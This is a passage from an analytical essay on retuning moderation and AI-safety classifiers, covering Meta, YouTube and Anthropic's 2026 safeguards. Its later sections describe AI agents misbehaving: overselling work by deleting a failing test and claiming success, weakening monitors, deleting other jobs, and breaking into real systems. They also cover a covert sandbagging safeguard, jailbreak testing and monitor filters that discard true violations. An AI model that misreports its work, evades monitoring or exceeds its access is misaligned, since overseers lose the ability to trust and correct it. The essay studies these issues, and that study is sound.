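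Pinterest can estimate its misses because people also check a sample of the items that passed. The system records each item's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly, as Stripe does with the payments it releases. Pinterest also caps the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but could make it too low.

These labels also made retraining safer. In a test on six months of past data, Pinterest's researchers retrained the model each month on 50,000 examples and tested it on the following month. They measured the share of low-quality items that would get through if the half with the lowest scores passed without review. The average was 21.7% with no retraining, 17.7% with retraining on a representative random sample, and 13.3% with the best method, which added recent and uncertain cases to the random ones but rejected any mixture that differed too much from normal traffic.

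The collapse mentioned earlier came after retraining on the model's own errors, in a separate test on the final month. The retrained model missed 72% of low-quality items. Random scores would have missed 50%, so the model had learned to rank many low-quality items as safer than good ones. This may be because a model's errors are cases where its usual clues point to the wrong answer, so a model that trains only on those cases may learn to reverse the clues.

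### When the label may be wrong

Pinterest also checks its training material. A "teacher" model receives an item with the human decision and must explain the decision without changing it. Another model checks whether the explanation fits the image and the label. In a sample of these explanations, 92.2% were faithful and 7.8% were doubtful.

Of the doubtful cases, 44.4% (about 3.5% of the whole sample) appeared to result from annotation noise, meaning a problem with the human label, and Pinterest marked them for removal. Another 38.8% were mistakes by the teacher model, which it could correct by trying again.

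Removing bad labels should improve the classifier, but a model can also flag a correct human decision as a bad label if it hasn't learned to classify that kind of case. If the company discards such decisions, it loses corrections that could have taught the model something new. A second person could settle these cases without seeing either model's output. *PinSieve* doesn't report such a test, or whether removing the doubtful labels improved the classifier.

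Pinterest sorts the misses it finds into three main causes: the model misread the image, its score was badly calibrated, or the policy was ambiguous. *PinSieve* doesn't report how common each cause is, although the remedies differ. Moving the threshold may help with badly calibrated scores, but if moderators read the policy differently, someone has to clarify it before more of their labels will help.

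### Four posts a minute

Many moderators have to decide quickly. The Star (2019) reported that contract workers in India who checked Facebook and Instagram for nudity each viewed 2,000 posts in an eight-hour shift on a busy day, or about one every 14 seconds without breaks. In the laboratory experiments described earlier, a few hours of work often affected people's judgments less than a change in the frequency of violations did. But those experiments didn't involve months of disturbing images, and a moderator with 14 seconds per post has little time to check a rule or the post's context.

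Facebook asked its moderators to review more than 10 million posts a week and aimed for an error rate below 1%, according to Vice. Moderators who met that target could still make almost 100,000 mistakes a week.

A low error rate can also hide a large share of wrongful removals. Suppose moderators review 10,000 posts, of which 500 break the rules. They remove all 500, along with 50 harmless posts. Their error rate is 0.5%, but one in 11 removals is wrong. A moderator who left everything up would still be right 95% of the time. A company that scores moderators on overall accuracy therefore gives them a reason to choose the more common answer in their queue when they are unsure. The company could detect this bias by scoring decisions on harmless and violating posts separately.

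The published figures on workload and accuracy targets don't show that tired moderators become more lenient. A company could test this by giving moderators the same settled cases at different points in a shift, but the figures don't come from such a test.

### Facebook's cuts to the review of complaints

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents, including an August 2019 note titled "Cost control: a hate speech exploration". Aryan, Mukul and Singh report in *As hate content spiked, cost cuts at Facebook hit its review team* that Facebook was spending more than $2 million a week on reviewing hate speech and had planned to cut that cost by 15% by the end of June 2019. Nearly three-quarters of the cost came from reviewing posts that users or other outsiders had reported.

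The note proposed reviewing fewer user reports, fewer posts found by software and fewer appeals. Its author wrote that cost reductions were "coming no matter what we do". Thalen also reports in *Leaked docs show how Facebook tries to keep costs down* that one suggestion was to add "friction" to the appeals process.

Facebook had a reasonable case for reviewing fewer reports, since at most 25% of them led to action. By the formula used earlier for bank alerts, reviewing a typical report is worthwhile only if a missed violation is at least three times as bad as a wasted review. Facebook could have saved money by reviewing only a random sample of the reports that looked harmless, to see what it was missing.

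A spokesperson denied that the note called for budget cuts or that Facebook had made any, and said that the hours spent on hate speech had increased every year. But other internal documents showed that in 2019 Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints, according to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries part of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Both accounts could be true if reviewers spent more hours in total but fewer on complaints. If the Journal's account is right, Facebook limited review time for business reasons without announcing it, and neither the moderators' corrections nor a change in the rule against hate speech caused the cut.

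The cut also made Facebook's software look better. Facebook published a "proactive rate":

$$\text{proactive rate} = \frac{\text{removals that software found before users did}}{\text{all removals}}$$

Suppose software finds 100 of the posts that Facebook removes and users find another 100. The proactive rate, which is the share of removed posts that software found, is 50%. If reviewers then have time to remove only 25 of the posts users find, the rate rises to 80%, although the software hasn't improved and Facebook removes 75 fewer posts. Facebook's actual proactive rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% to more than 97% over several years. The documents don't show how much of this increase came from reviewing fewer complaints.

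Facebook's engineers were much less optimistic about the software. In 2019 one estimated that it removed posts responsible for only 2% of views of hate speech on the site, and in March 2021 a team put the figure at 3% to 5%. Rosen responded that the proactive rate doesn't show what Facebook misses, and that the best measure is prevalence, the share of all views that go to violating content. The prevalence of hate speech had fallen by almost half in nine months, to 0.05%. These figures are compatible because Facebook could remove little of the hate speech on its site and still reduce views of it by showing doubtful posts to fewer people.

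Complaints, like cardholders' disputes, also provide labels that don't depend on the classifier's score. When a company reviews fewer complaints, it learns about fewer of the posts its classifier missed. But users can have their own reasons to complain. In Syria, supporters of President Bashar Assad reported dissidents' posts in large numbers to get them removed, according to MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021). If reviewers accepted such reports uncritically, a classifier trained on their decisions could learn to remove posts by Assad's opponents, so outsiders can also capture a standard by making it stricter.

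### The case for removing less

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would focus on illegal content and the most serious violations. For lesser violations, Meta would wait for someone to report a post before acting. It would also require much higher confidence before its filters removed anything. Zuckerberg called this a trade-off and said, "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

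Meta had evidence that it was removing too much. It removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, not counting its work against large-scale spam attacks. Rosen had said in 2021 that a low threshold for removal would harm people who describe their experiences of hate speech or condemn it.

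FIRE, an American free-speech group, welcomed the change because automated systems inevitably flag some innocent posts. It also approved of Meta's plan to require several people to agree before removing some content.

Meta counts a removal as a mistake only if the post followed Meta's rules. Those rules forbid many legal things, such as some insults, so the figure excludes lawful posts that broke them. Anyone who thinks the rules were too restrictive would therefore put the amount of lawful speech lost much higher. Others argue that leaving more abuse online also restricts speech. An opinion article published by UNIS Vienna, a United Nations information service, warned that the change would expose refugees, LGBTIQ+ people and other minorities to more hatred and would harm free expression for many of them.

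Meta announced the change as a policy, and much of its retuning followed from that policy. The company raised thresholds, added layers of review and audited its automated systems, switching off those that made too many mistakes until it could improve them. Evidence of false positives influenced the monitor, but as part of a public decision to accept more misses. This differs from a threshold that rises a little each month because reviewers keep overturning flags.

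### Fewer mistakes, or fewer removals

By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the total reduction at more than 75%. But a company that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgment doesn't improve. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, raised this objection and said the drop came partly from Meta looking for fewer violations.

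Meta's later figures suggest that both explanations are partly right. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) was the first to give the worldwide precision of Meta's removals, which was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision in the first half of 2026 at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

Suppose the share of removals that were wrong fell from 15%, the middle of Meta's estimate for December 2024, to 9%. If the number of removals stayed the same, mistakes would fall by 40%. For mistakes to fall by 75%, removals would also have to fall by about 58%. The comparison is rough because the 75% figure covers only the United States, while the precision figures are global. But it suggests that better accuracy alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

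Precision also can't measure how much violating content Meta leaves up. Meta's prevalence figures are meant to measure this, and they changed most clearly for violent and graphic content on Facebook. The table includes figures from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and the other reports.

| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
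| January–March 2025 | About 0.09% | More people shared such content, and Meta worked to reduce mistakes |
| April–June 2025 | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and workflows for reviewers, which affected how they labelled samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

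Prevalence roughly tripled between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2026. The increase can't all be attributed to the January policy, because the measurement changed too. Meta estimates prevalence from samples that reviewers label, and it retrained those reviewers, so the same posts could get different labels. Meta could separate the two effects by having the retrained reviewers relabel a sample from 2024. Still, Meta says its efforts to reduce mistakes caused the increase in the second quarter of 2025 and part of the increase in the first. It later took steps to limit the rise, including better enforcement guidance.

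Meta reported little change in prevalence for most other kinds of content, which is evidence against the fear that higher thresholds would cause a general surge in violations. But prevalence covers only what the current rules forbid, and Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta had also relaxed its rules on hate speech. A post that breaks the old rule but not the new one no longer counts, even if just as many people see it.

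### A revenue limit on fraud enforcement

In November 2025, Reuters used internal documents to describe Meta's unannounced limits on action against fraudulent advertisers, in an article collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software predicted with at least 95% certainty that the advertiser was committing fraud. Below that threshold, Meta charged advertisers it suspected of fraud higher prices, which the documents called "penalty bids".

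If Meta can only ban an advertiser or do nothing, the formula for bank alerts applies here too. The 95% threshold would then suit a company that considers one wrongly banned advertiser as bad as 19 fraudsters who stay. If the software's estimates are accurate, among 1,000 advertisers with a score of 90%, 900 are fraudsters whom Meta would not ban. By comparison, about 9% of the posts that Meta removes from Facebook are removed by mistake. A ban can do more damage than the loss of one post, which might justify more caution, but the extra caution also favours Meta's paying customers.

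Penalty bids discourage suspected scammers without banning them. They also bring Meta more money from each fraudulent ad that still runs. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said that the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

The documents also describe a limit on how much revenue the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could cost Meta. In the first half of 2025, the limit was 0.15% of the company's total revenue, or about $135 million. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the team's manager wrote. Another document put revenue from the scam ads with the highest legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months. Even if the team never blocked an honest advertiser, the limit would have let it remove less than 4% of that revenue.

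Honest ads blocked by mistake also counted towards the limit. If they made up a fifth of the lost revenue, the team could block only $108 million of fraudulent advertising before reaching the $135 million limit. This would give the team a reason to act only when it was most certain of fraud. A fixed limit would also become stricter in practice as fraud increased, like the alert quota at U.S. Bank.

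Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets lend this some support. Meta estimated that scams and other banned ads made up 10.1% of its revenue in 2024, and it aimed to cut that share to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That drop is far larger than 0.15 percentage points, but other teams could have contributed to it, and honest advertisers could have replaced some of the lost revenue. Stone also called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads.

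Other documents suggest that large customers got more lenient treatment. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. A large account runs more ads, so it would collect more strikes even if the same share of its ads broke the rules. Comparing those shares would be fairer than comparing strike counts.

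Commercial influence is clearest in Meta's business in China. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team and let new Chinese agencies join, and by the middle of 2025 the share had risen to 16%. When one employee asked in May 2025 whether Meta would punish the large agencies behind many of the banned ads, a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high".

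Stone said the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including China. He also said Meta had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners in 18 months. The documents show staff weighing revenue when they decided whether to enforce the rules, which is much closer to capture than to drift, but they don't establish why Meta disbanded the team.

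Human review could even keep fraudulent ads running. When software flagged an ad from one of Meta's main Chinese agencies, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it. If staff were busy, this could take days or never happen. According to one document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach huge audiences.

Meta's written rules caused further misses. Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, but Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules. The rest, in their words, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A moderator who followed the rules would have overturned flags on about 112 of these scams, and a classifier trained on those decisions would have learned not to flag similar ones.

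Users could have helped correct such errors, but Meta often ignored their reports. In 2023 its safety staff estimated that users sent about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. It hoped to reduce that to 75%. The earlier formula gives the effect on recall if every missed scam led to a valid report and the monitor learned from each one Meta accepted. With reviewers wrongly overturning 5% of real flags each round, recall would settle at about 44% if Meta accepted 4% of reports and 83% if it accepted 25%.

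### YouTube's private instructions

YouTube loosened its standard through instructions to moderators. *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes training material from December 2024. YouTube had previously removed a video of public interest if a quarter of it broke the rules, but from 18 December it allowed up to half. Moderators who had doubts were to ask their superiors instead of removing the video.

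This was a deliberate policy that YouTube hadn't announced, so it isn't quite like either Meta's public change or a business limit. The material doesn't mention revenue. The Times linked the change to Republican pressure on social media companies, and one critic said such changes save money and keep users watching. YouTube's spokesperson said the company regularly updates its guidance to reflect new kinds of public discussion, and that it had tightened its rules on gambling.

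Under the earlier standard, YouTube had sometimes removed political speech of obvious public interest, including recordings of local council meetings and a discussion between Florida's governor and a group of scientists. Allowing more of a long video to break the rules makes some sense, because removing the video also removes the parts that follow them. One training example was a 43-minute video about cabinet appointments that contained a slur against a transgender person. YouTube kept the video up because it had found only one violation.

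Much also depends on the moderator's judgment. For example, YouTube left up a video that falsely said Covid vaccines alter people's genes, partly because it discussed current news and didn't explicitly tell viewers not to get vaccinated. The video later disappeared from the site for unclear reasons.

The new instructions could reach a classifier through moderators' decisions. Suppose 20 minutes of an hour-long political video break the rules. A moderator would have removed the video in November 2024 but left it up in January 2025. A classifier trained on decisions from both months would get contradictory labels, and one trained only on January's would learn the looser standard. An outsider who saw only the labels might conclude that the moderators had drifted, even though they were following new instructions.

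YouTube said it removed 192,586 videos for hateful and abusive content in the first quarter of 2025, 22% more than a year earlier. People may have uploaded more such videos, so the increase doesn't show that YouTube's standard stayed the same.

### When AI takes over the review

During 2026 Meta began replacing many of its human reviewers with AI. By June, AI handled half of its content review, and the company planned to raise this to 90%, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. Meta had already started using language models to take posts out of reviewers' queues when the models were highly confident that the posts were harmless. This saves time, but unless Meta checks a sample of those posts, moderators can't correct the models' confident mistakes.

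The change may improve accuracy. Meta said that in its latest tests, the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against violating content and found 10% more real violations. It also credited language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026. If these results hold up, Meta has reduced both kinds of error, which it couldn't have done just by raising or lowering a threshold.

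But Meta employees complained to the Guardian that the AI often misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removes posts it shouldn't, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). Some teams had lost a third or half of their staff. A system can do better than people on average and still do worse in some languages, so Meta's overall figures don't disprove these complaints.

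People whose accounts are wrongly banned may also find it hard to reach a human. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their appeals often go to another AI. If the second system makes the same mistake as the first, it will reject a valid appeal, and the company may take the rejection as confirmation that the ban was right.

Meta also said in March 2026 that it would start using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content. If similar models remove posts, judge appeals and label the samples used to measure prevalence, they could all make the same mistake, and it would not show up in Meta's published figures. To check, Meta could have people label a random sample of posts in each language, including posts the AI had left up, without seeing the AI's verdicts.

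## What AI companies have disclosed about retuning their safeguards

Companies that sell AI models also run classifiers that check users' requests and the models' answers. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic made the classifiers on one model, Claude Fable 5, stricter and then more lenient, and publicly explained each change. These classifiers differ from AI auditors, which look for misconduct by the AI itself. But Anthropic faced the same trade-off between false positives and false negatives, and its customers were far more likely to notice the false positives.

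### A deliberately broad start

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It gave a small group of cybersecurity organisations the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. Anthropic thought the model could give real help to someone planning a cyberattack or designing a dangerous virus, so it gave Fable 5 classifiers to flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier fired, the user saw a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

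Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to fire on many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions overall, but most requests about biology and chemistry fell back. Anthropic said it preferred these false positives to delaying the release, and promised to reduce them as quickly as it could.

By the formula for bank alerts, a company that considers a missed harmful request 9,999 times as bad as a needless fallback should block any request with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Anthropic hasn't published such a ratio, but it says misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and users who get a fallback still receive an answer from a capable model. A wide safety margin is reasonable on those assumptions.

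### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Complaints began within hours. The angriest were about a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the paragraph disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling". Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but found its safeguards in general "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

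Anthropic apologised the next day and said that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like the others. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's reason for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives".

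Users can't complain about false positives they don't know about. Anthropic could count them by reviewing flagged requests, but outsiders couldn't check its count. Making the safeguard visible gave users a way to report mistakes, and Anthropic warned that they might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. More complaints after such a change would therefore be weak evidence that a classifier had become less accurate.

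Feedback from users is still one-sided, because someone who gets forbidden help is unlikely to report it. Anthropic also invites security researchers to report requests that should have been blocked. It keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including requests that no classifier flagged, so it could look for other misses by having people label a random sample of those requests.

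### Stricter in July

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same, and it considered the behaviour a borderline case that posed little danger.

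Even so, Anthropic trained a stricter cybersecurity classifier in consultation with the government, which lifted the controls on 30 June. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't publish how many more. According to Anthropic, researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

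In this case, a government that could stop Anthropic from selling the model put pressure on it to make the classifier stricter. That isn't capture as defined here, since the government doesn't profit from fewer flags. But if Anthropic's account of the danger is right, programmers had to put up with more false alarms so that the classifier could block something they could already do with older models.

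### More lenient in August

On 7 August Anthropic announced that a new biology classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the process. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed requests from blocked ones, to describe harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then used the revised rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier.

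Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or teach them biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, by then the newer Opus 5, because the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. Fable 5 therefore remained unusable for professional biology research.

Anthropic says that the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from those with a dangerous use, and that the boundary between allowed and blocked requests moved, which narrowed the safety margin. In the terms used for human reviewers, the first change raises *d′* and the second raises *c*. Only the first can reduce false positives without letting more harmful requests through.

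As a made-up example, suppose the launch classifier fired on 50% of harmless biology requests and 99.9% of harmful ones. Cutting the rate for harmless requests by 85% would bring it to 7.5%. If Anthropic had only moved the boundary, the formula for *d′* implies that the classifier would catch about 95% of harmful requests, and misses would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 49 in 1,000. To keep catching 99.9% of them, *d′* would have to rise from about 3.1 to 4.5. Harmful requests are rare, so fallbacks would drop by about 85% either way.

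### Which figures bear on recall

Anthropic published some evidence about misses with each change, but each time it measured something different.

| Change in 2026 | Evidence on false positives | Evidence on misses |
|---|---|---|
| June: launch with broad classifiers | Fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak found in over 1,000 hours of an outside bug bounty; no help with harmful single requests in one partner's cybersecurity test |
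| July: stricter cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding requests flagged, no figure | One reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
| August: narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | The classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content |

A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Failing to find a universal jailbreak is reassuring, but it doesn't measure the classifiers' recall, which is the share of harmful requests they catch. The UK's AI Security Institute had also made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. The July figure resembles recall, but it covers only one technique, which Anthropic had trained the classifier to block.

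In August, Anthropic gave no figure for how many harmful requests its classifier missed. A classifier that "generally" triggers might catch 990 of 1,000 such requests, or it might catch 900 and miss ten times as many. No AI company appears to have published a safeguard's recall on the same cases across successive retunings.

Results on whole tasks can't fill the gap, because a long task gives a classifier many chances to fire. For example, a classifier that catches each step of a ten-step task only 30% of the time, independently, will still fire at least once in 97% of such tasks. Anthropic reports that, in tests without evasion attempts, the launch classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. Its system card adds that, with fallbacks switched on, Fable 5 performed about as well on such tasks as Opus 4.8.

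The closest thing to a recall figure was published in October, for a different safeguard. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation immediately after replying. The assessment gives the type of harm, if any, a priority for human review, and a one-sentence reason. With a false-positive rate of 1%, this method caught 78% of the Fable 5 conversations that a stronger classifier labeled as possibly harmful, and 94% of the high-priority conversations.

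These figures are calculated as if the stronger classifier's verdicts were correct. If that classifier finds only 80% of harmful conversations, self-assessment catches between 62% and 82% of them, depending on how many of the classifier's misses it catches. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, about 7% of flagged conversations would actually be harmful.

Still, Anthropic has used the method to find large-scale misuse that its other methods missed and to improve its other classifiers. A second detector with different weaknesses can supply labels for some cases that the first never flagged. It is less useful for finding mistakes that both detectors make.

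### Recalibration or loosening

Several facts suggest that the August update was sound recalibration. Anthropic had said at launch, before any complaints, that the classifiers were too broad and that it would narrow them. It put the new standard in writing and asked experts about it. It also kept blocking professional research, although those users had much to gain from the model. Five weeks before the update, it had made its cybersecurity classifier stricter.

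But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer fallbacks. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed its strong biology safeguards among the steps that had been "very costly to us commercially", in a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei was arguing that Anthropic accepts such costs for the sake of safety, and the fact that it kept the strictest blocks supports that claim, but the costs also give it a reason to loosen its safeguards.

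Under the bank formula, Anthropic could allow a type of request either because it learned that the chance of harm is lower than it thought, or because it decided that a miss is less bad, relative to a fallback, than it had previously judged. The second decision can also be legitimate, but it is a change of policy, and no improvement in the classifier can justify it.

The most useful evidence would be results for the old and new classifiers on the same reference set, along with how much recall Anthropic had decided beforehand it was willing to lose. The set would need to include dangerous requests that look like ordinary research, since a narrower safety margin is most likely to let those through. It would also help to know whether Anthropic had ever rejected a new classifier for missing too many dangerous requests.

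As a second test, using real traffic, Anthropic could run the old classifier on stored requests and give a random sample of those that only the new one allows to biosecurity specialists with no stake in the launch. The sample would have to be large. If one in 1,000 of these requests should have stayed blocked, the specialists would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

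Anthropic has good reason not to publish all of this, because detailed results could show attackers where a classifier is weakest. A single recall figure for each version would reveal much less, and an outside tester could see the details in confidence. Government researchers had already tested both versions of the cybersecurity safeguards by 30 June. The August announcement mentions outside experts who commented on the rules, but no outside test of the new classifier.

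Anthropic can also relieve the commercial pressure without changing the general threshold. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals more permissive biology safeguards on some of its models. A different threshold makes sense for them because a question about a virus is less likely to be dangerous when it comes from a verified vaccine researcher than from an anonymous account. However, the same pressure could then affect who gets verified.

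### Eleven months without a classifier

A safeguard can also fail without anyone retuning it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's commentary on Anthropic's report of the same name, describes how earlier biology classifiers blocked nothing from May 2025 to April 2026 for the contractors who rate and write training examples for Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models in that time.

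The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the log of flags. Reviewers therefore had nothing to correct and could not tell whether the lack of flags meant there was no misuse. Anthropic later had another model, Sonnet 5, search the transcripts the company still held. Sonnet 5 flagged 62, not counting deliberate safety tests. Anthropic found no concerning misuse among them, which is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 missed little of the misuse in the transcripts it searched.

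Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also concluded that other unknown problems of this kind were now more likely. Anthropic would have found the gap much sooner if it had sent a few known test requests through every channel each day, because the classifier would have failed to flag them.

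### Monitoring Anthropic's own agents

Anthropic uses AI auditors to check the agents its staff use. Its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers events up to mid-July, includes tests of this monitoring. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, that two AI monitors read records of the agents' work after the fact. A second stage filters out common false positives, and researchers review about 50 of the remaining cases a week.

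The filter cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also removed most of the true positives.

In the first example, such a filter would cut the monitor's 495 false flags to about 3. If it also discarded 60% of the 80 correct flags, 32 would remain. Precision would rise from 14% to about 92%, while recall would fall from 80% to 32%. Almost every flag that reached reviewers would be correct, but they would not see the 48 violations that the monitor had caught and the filter had removed.

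The filter may still be worth having. If researchers could review only 50 of the original 575 flags, chosen at random, they would find about seven violations, compared with 32 using the filter. Mowshowitz argues that the losses matter much less if they are random than if they follow a pattern, because a random filter would still let through some violations of every kind. Anthropic could check whether the losses follow a pattern by having people read a sample of what the filter discards.

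Coverage limits recall as well. According to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic's monitors cover all of some kinds of traffic but only 0.2% or less of others. Random sampling at 0.2% can still give a good estimate of how common violations are if there are enough of them, but it will miss nearly all of them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an incident in which unmonitored agents were working on a sensitive computing cluster and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. By the end of August, the company had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its most advanced models.

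### What METR could see

Anthropic gave METR a non-public version of the risk report to review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was probably low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

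They also thought less of the monitoring than the public evidence would support, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Anthropic withheld some weaknesses so that future models wouldn't learn about them from their training data. This was sensible, but a reader of the public report would probably overestimate the monitoring as a result.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and it relied entirely on what Anthropic had written. They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusions, but they couldn't draw their own sample of transcripts to look for misses. In a separate exercise in February and March, a METR employee spent three weeks testing the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

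Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments, none of which affected the conclusions. Veto rights could still bias the reviews that are published. If companies blocked their worst reviews, the public would see only the favourable ones, and reviewers who want to be invited back might soften their criticism without being asked.

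The terms had improved by the next month. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data as well as the private report. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The review covered a different part of the report, so it doesn't show whether better access would have changed METR's opinion of the monitoring.

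Preparing material for an outside reviewer can reveal incidents that an earlier search missed. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth in a set that the search had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. Anthropic first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

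Finding all four known incidents again is some evidence of good recall, but four is a very small sample. A search that catches 60% of such incidents would still find all four about 13% of the time.

### Two per cent of coding sessions

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has measured misconduct by AI agents outside the companies that build them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. AI judges looked for overselling and monitor evasion. In one case of overselling, an agent deleted a test it couldn't convert and then said the tests were converted. Monitor evasion means weakening checks or reviews without the user's permission.

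People were involved mainly in writing the rubrics. Transluce's researchers read individual sessions to choose the two behaviours, then gave Claude Fable a description of each along with annotated transcripts. Fable drafted a detailed rubric, which the researchers reviewed and rewrote by hand where necessary. They added worked examples from sessions that people had spot-checked. This should help prevent what happened with the security checklists, where a model revising the criteria on its own kept adding demands. But sessions that appear in a rubric can no longer be used as an independent test of the judge.

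The judges also marked some sessions as severe because the misconduct was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight to a live product.

| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

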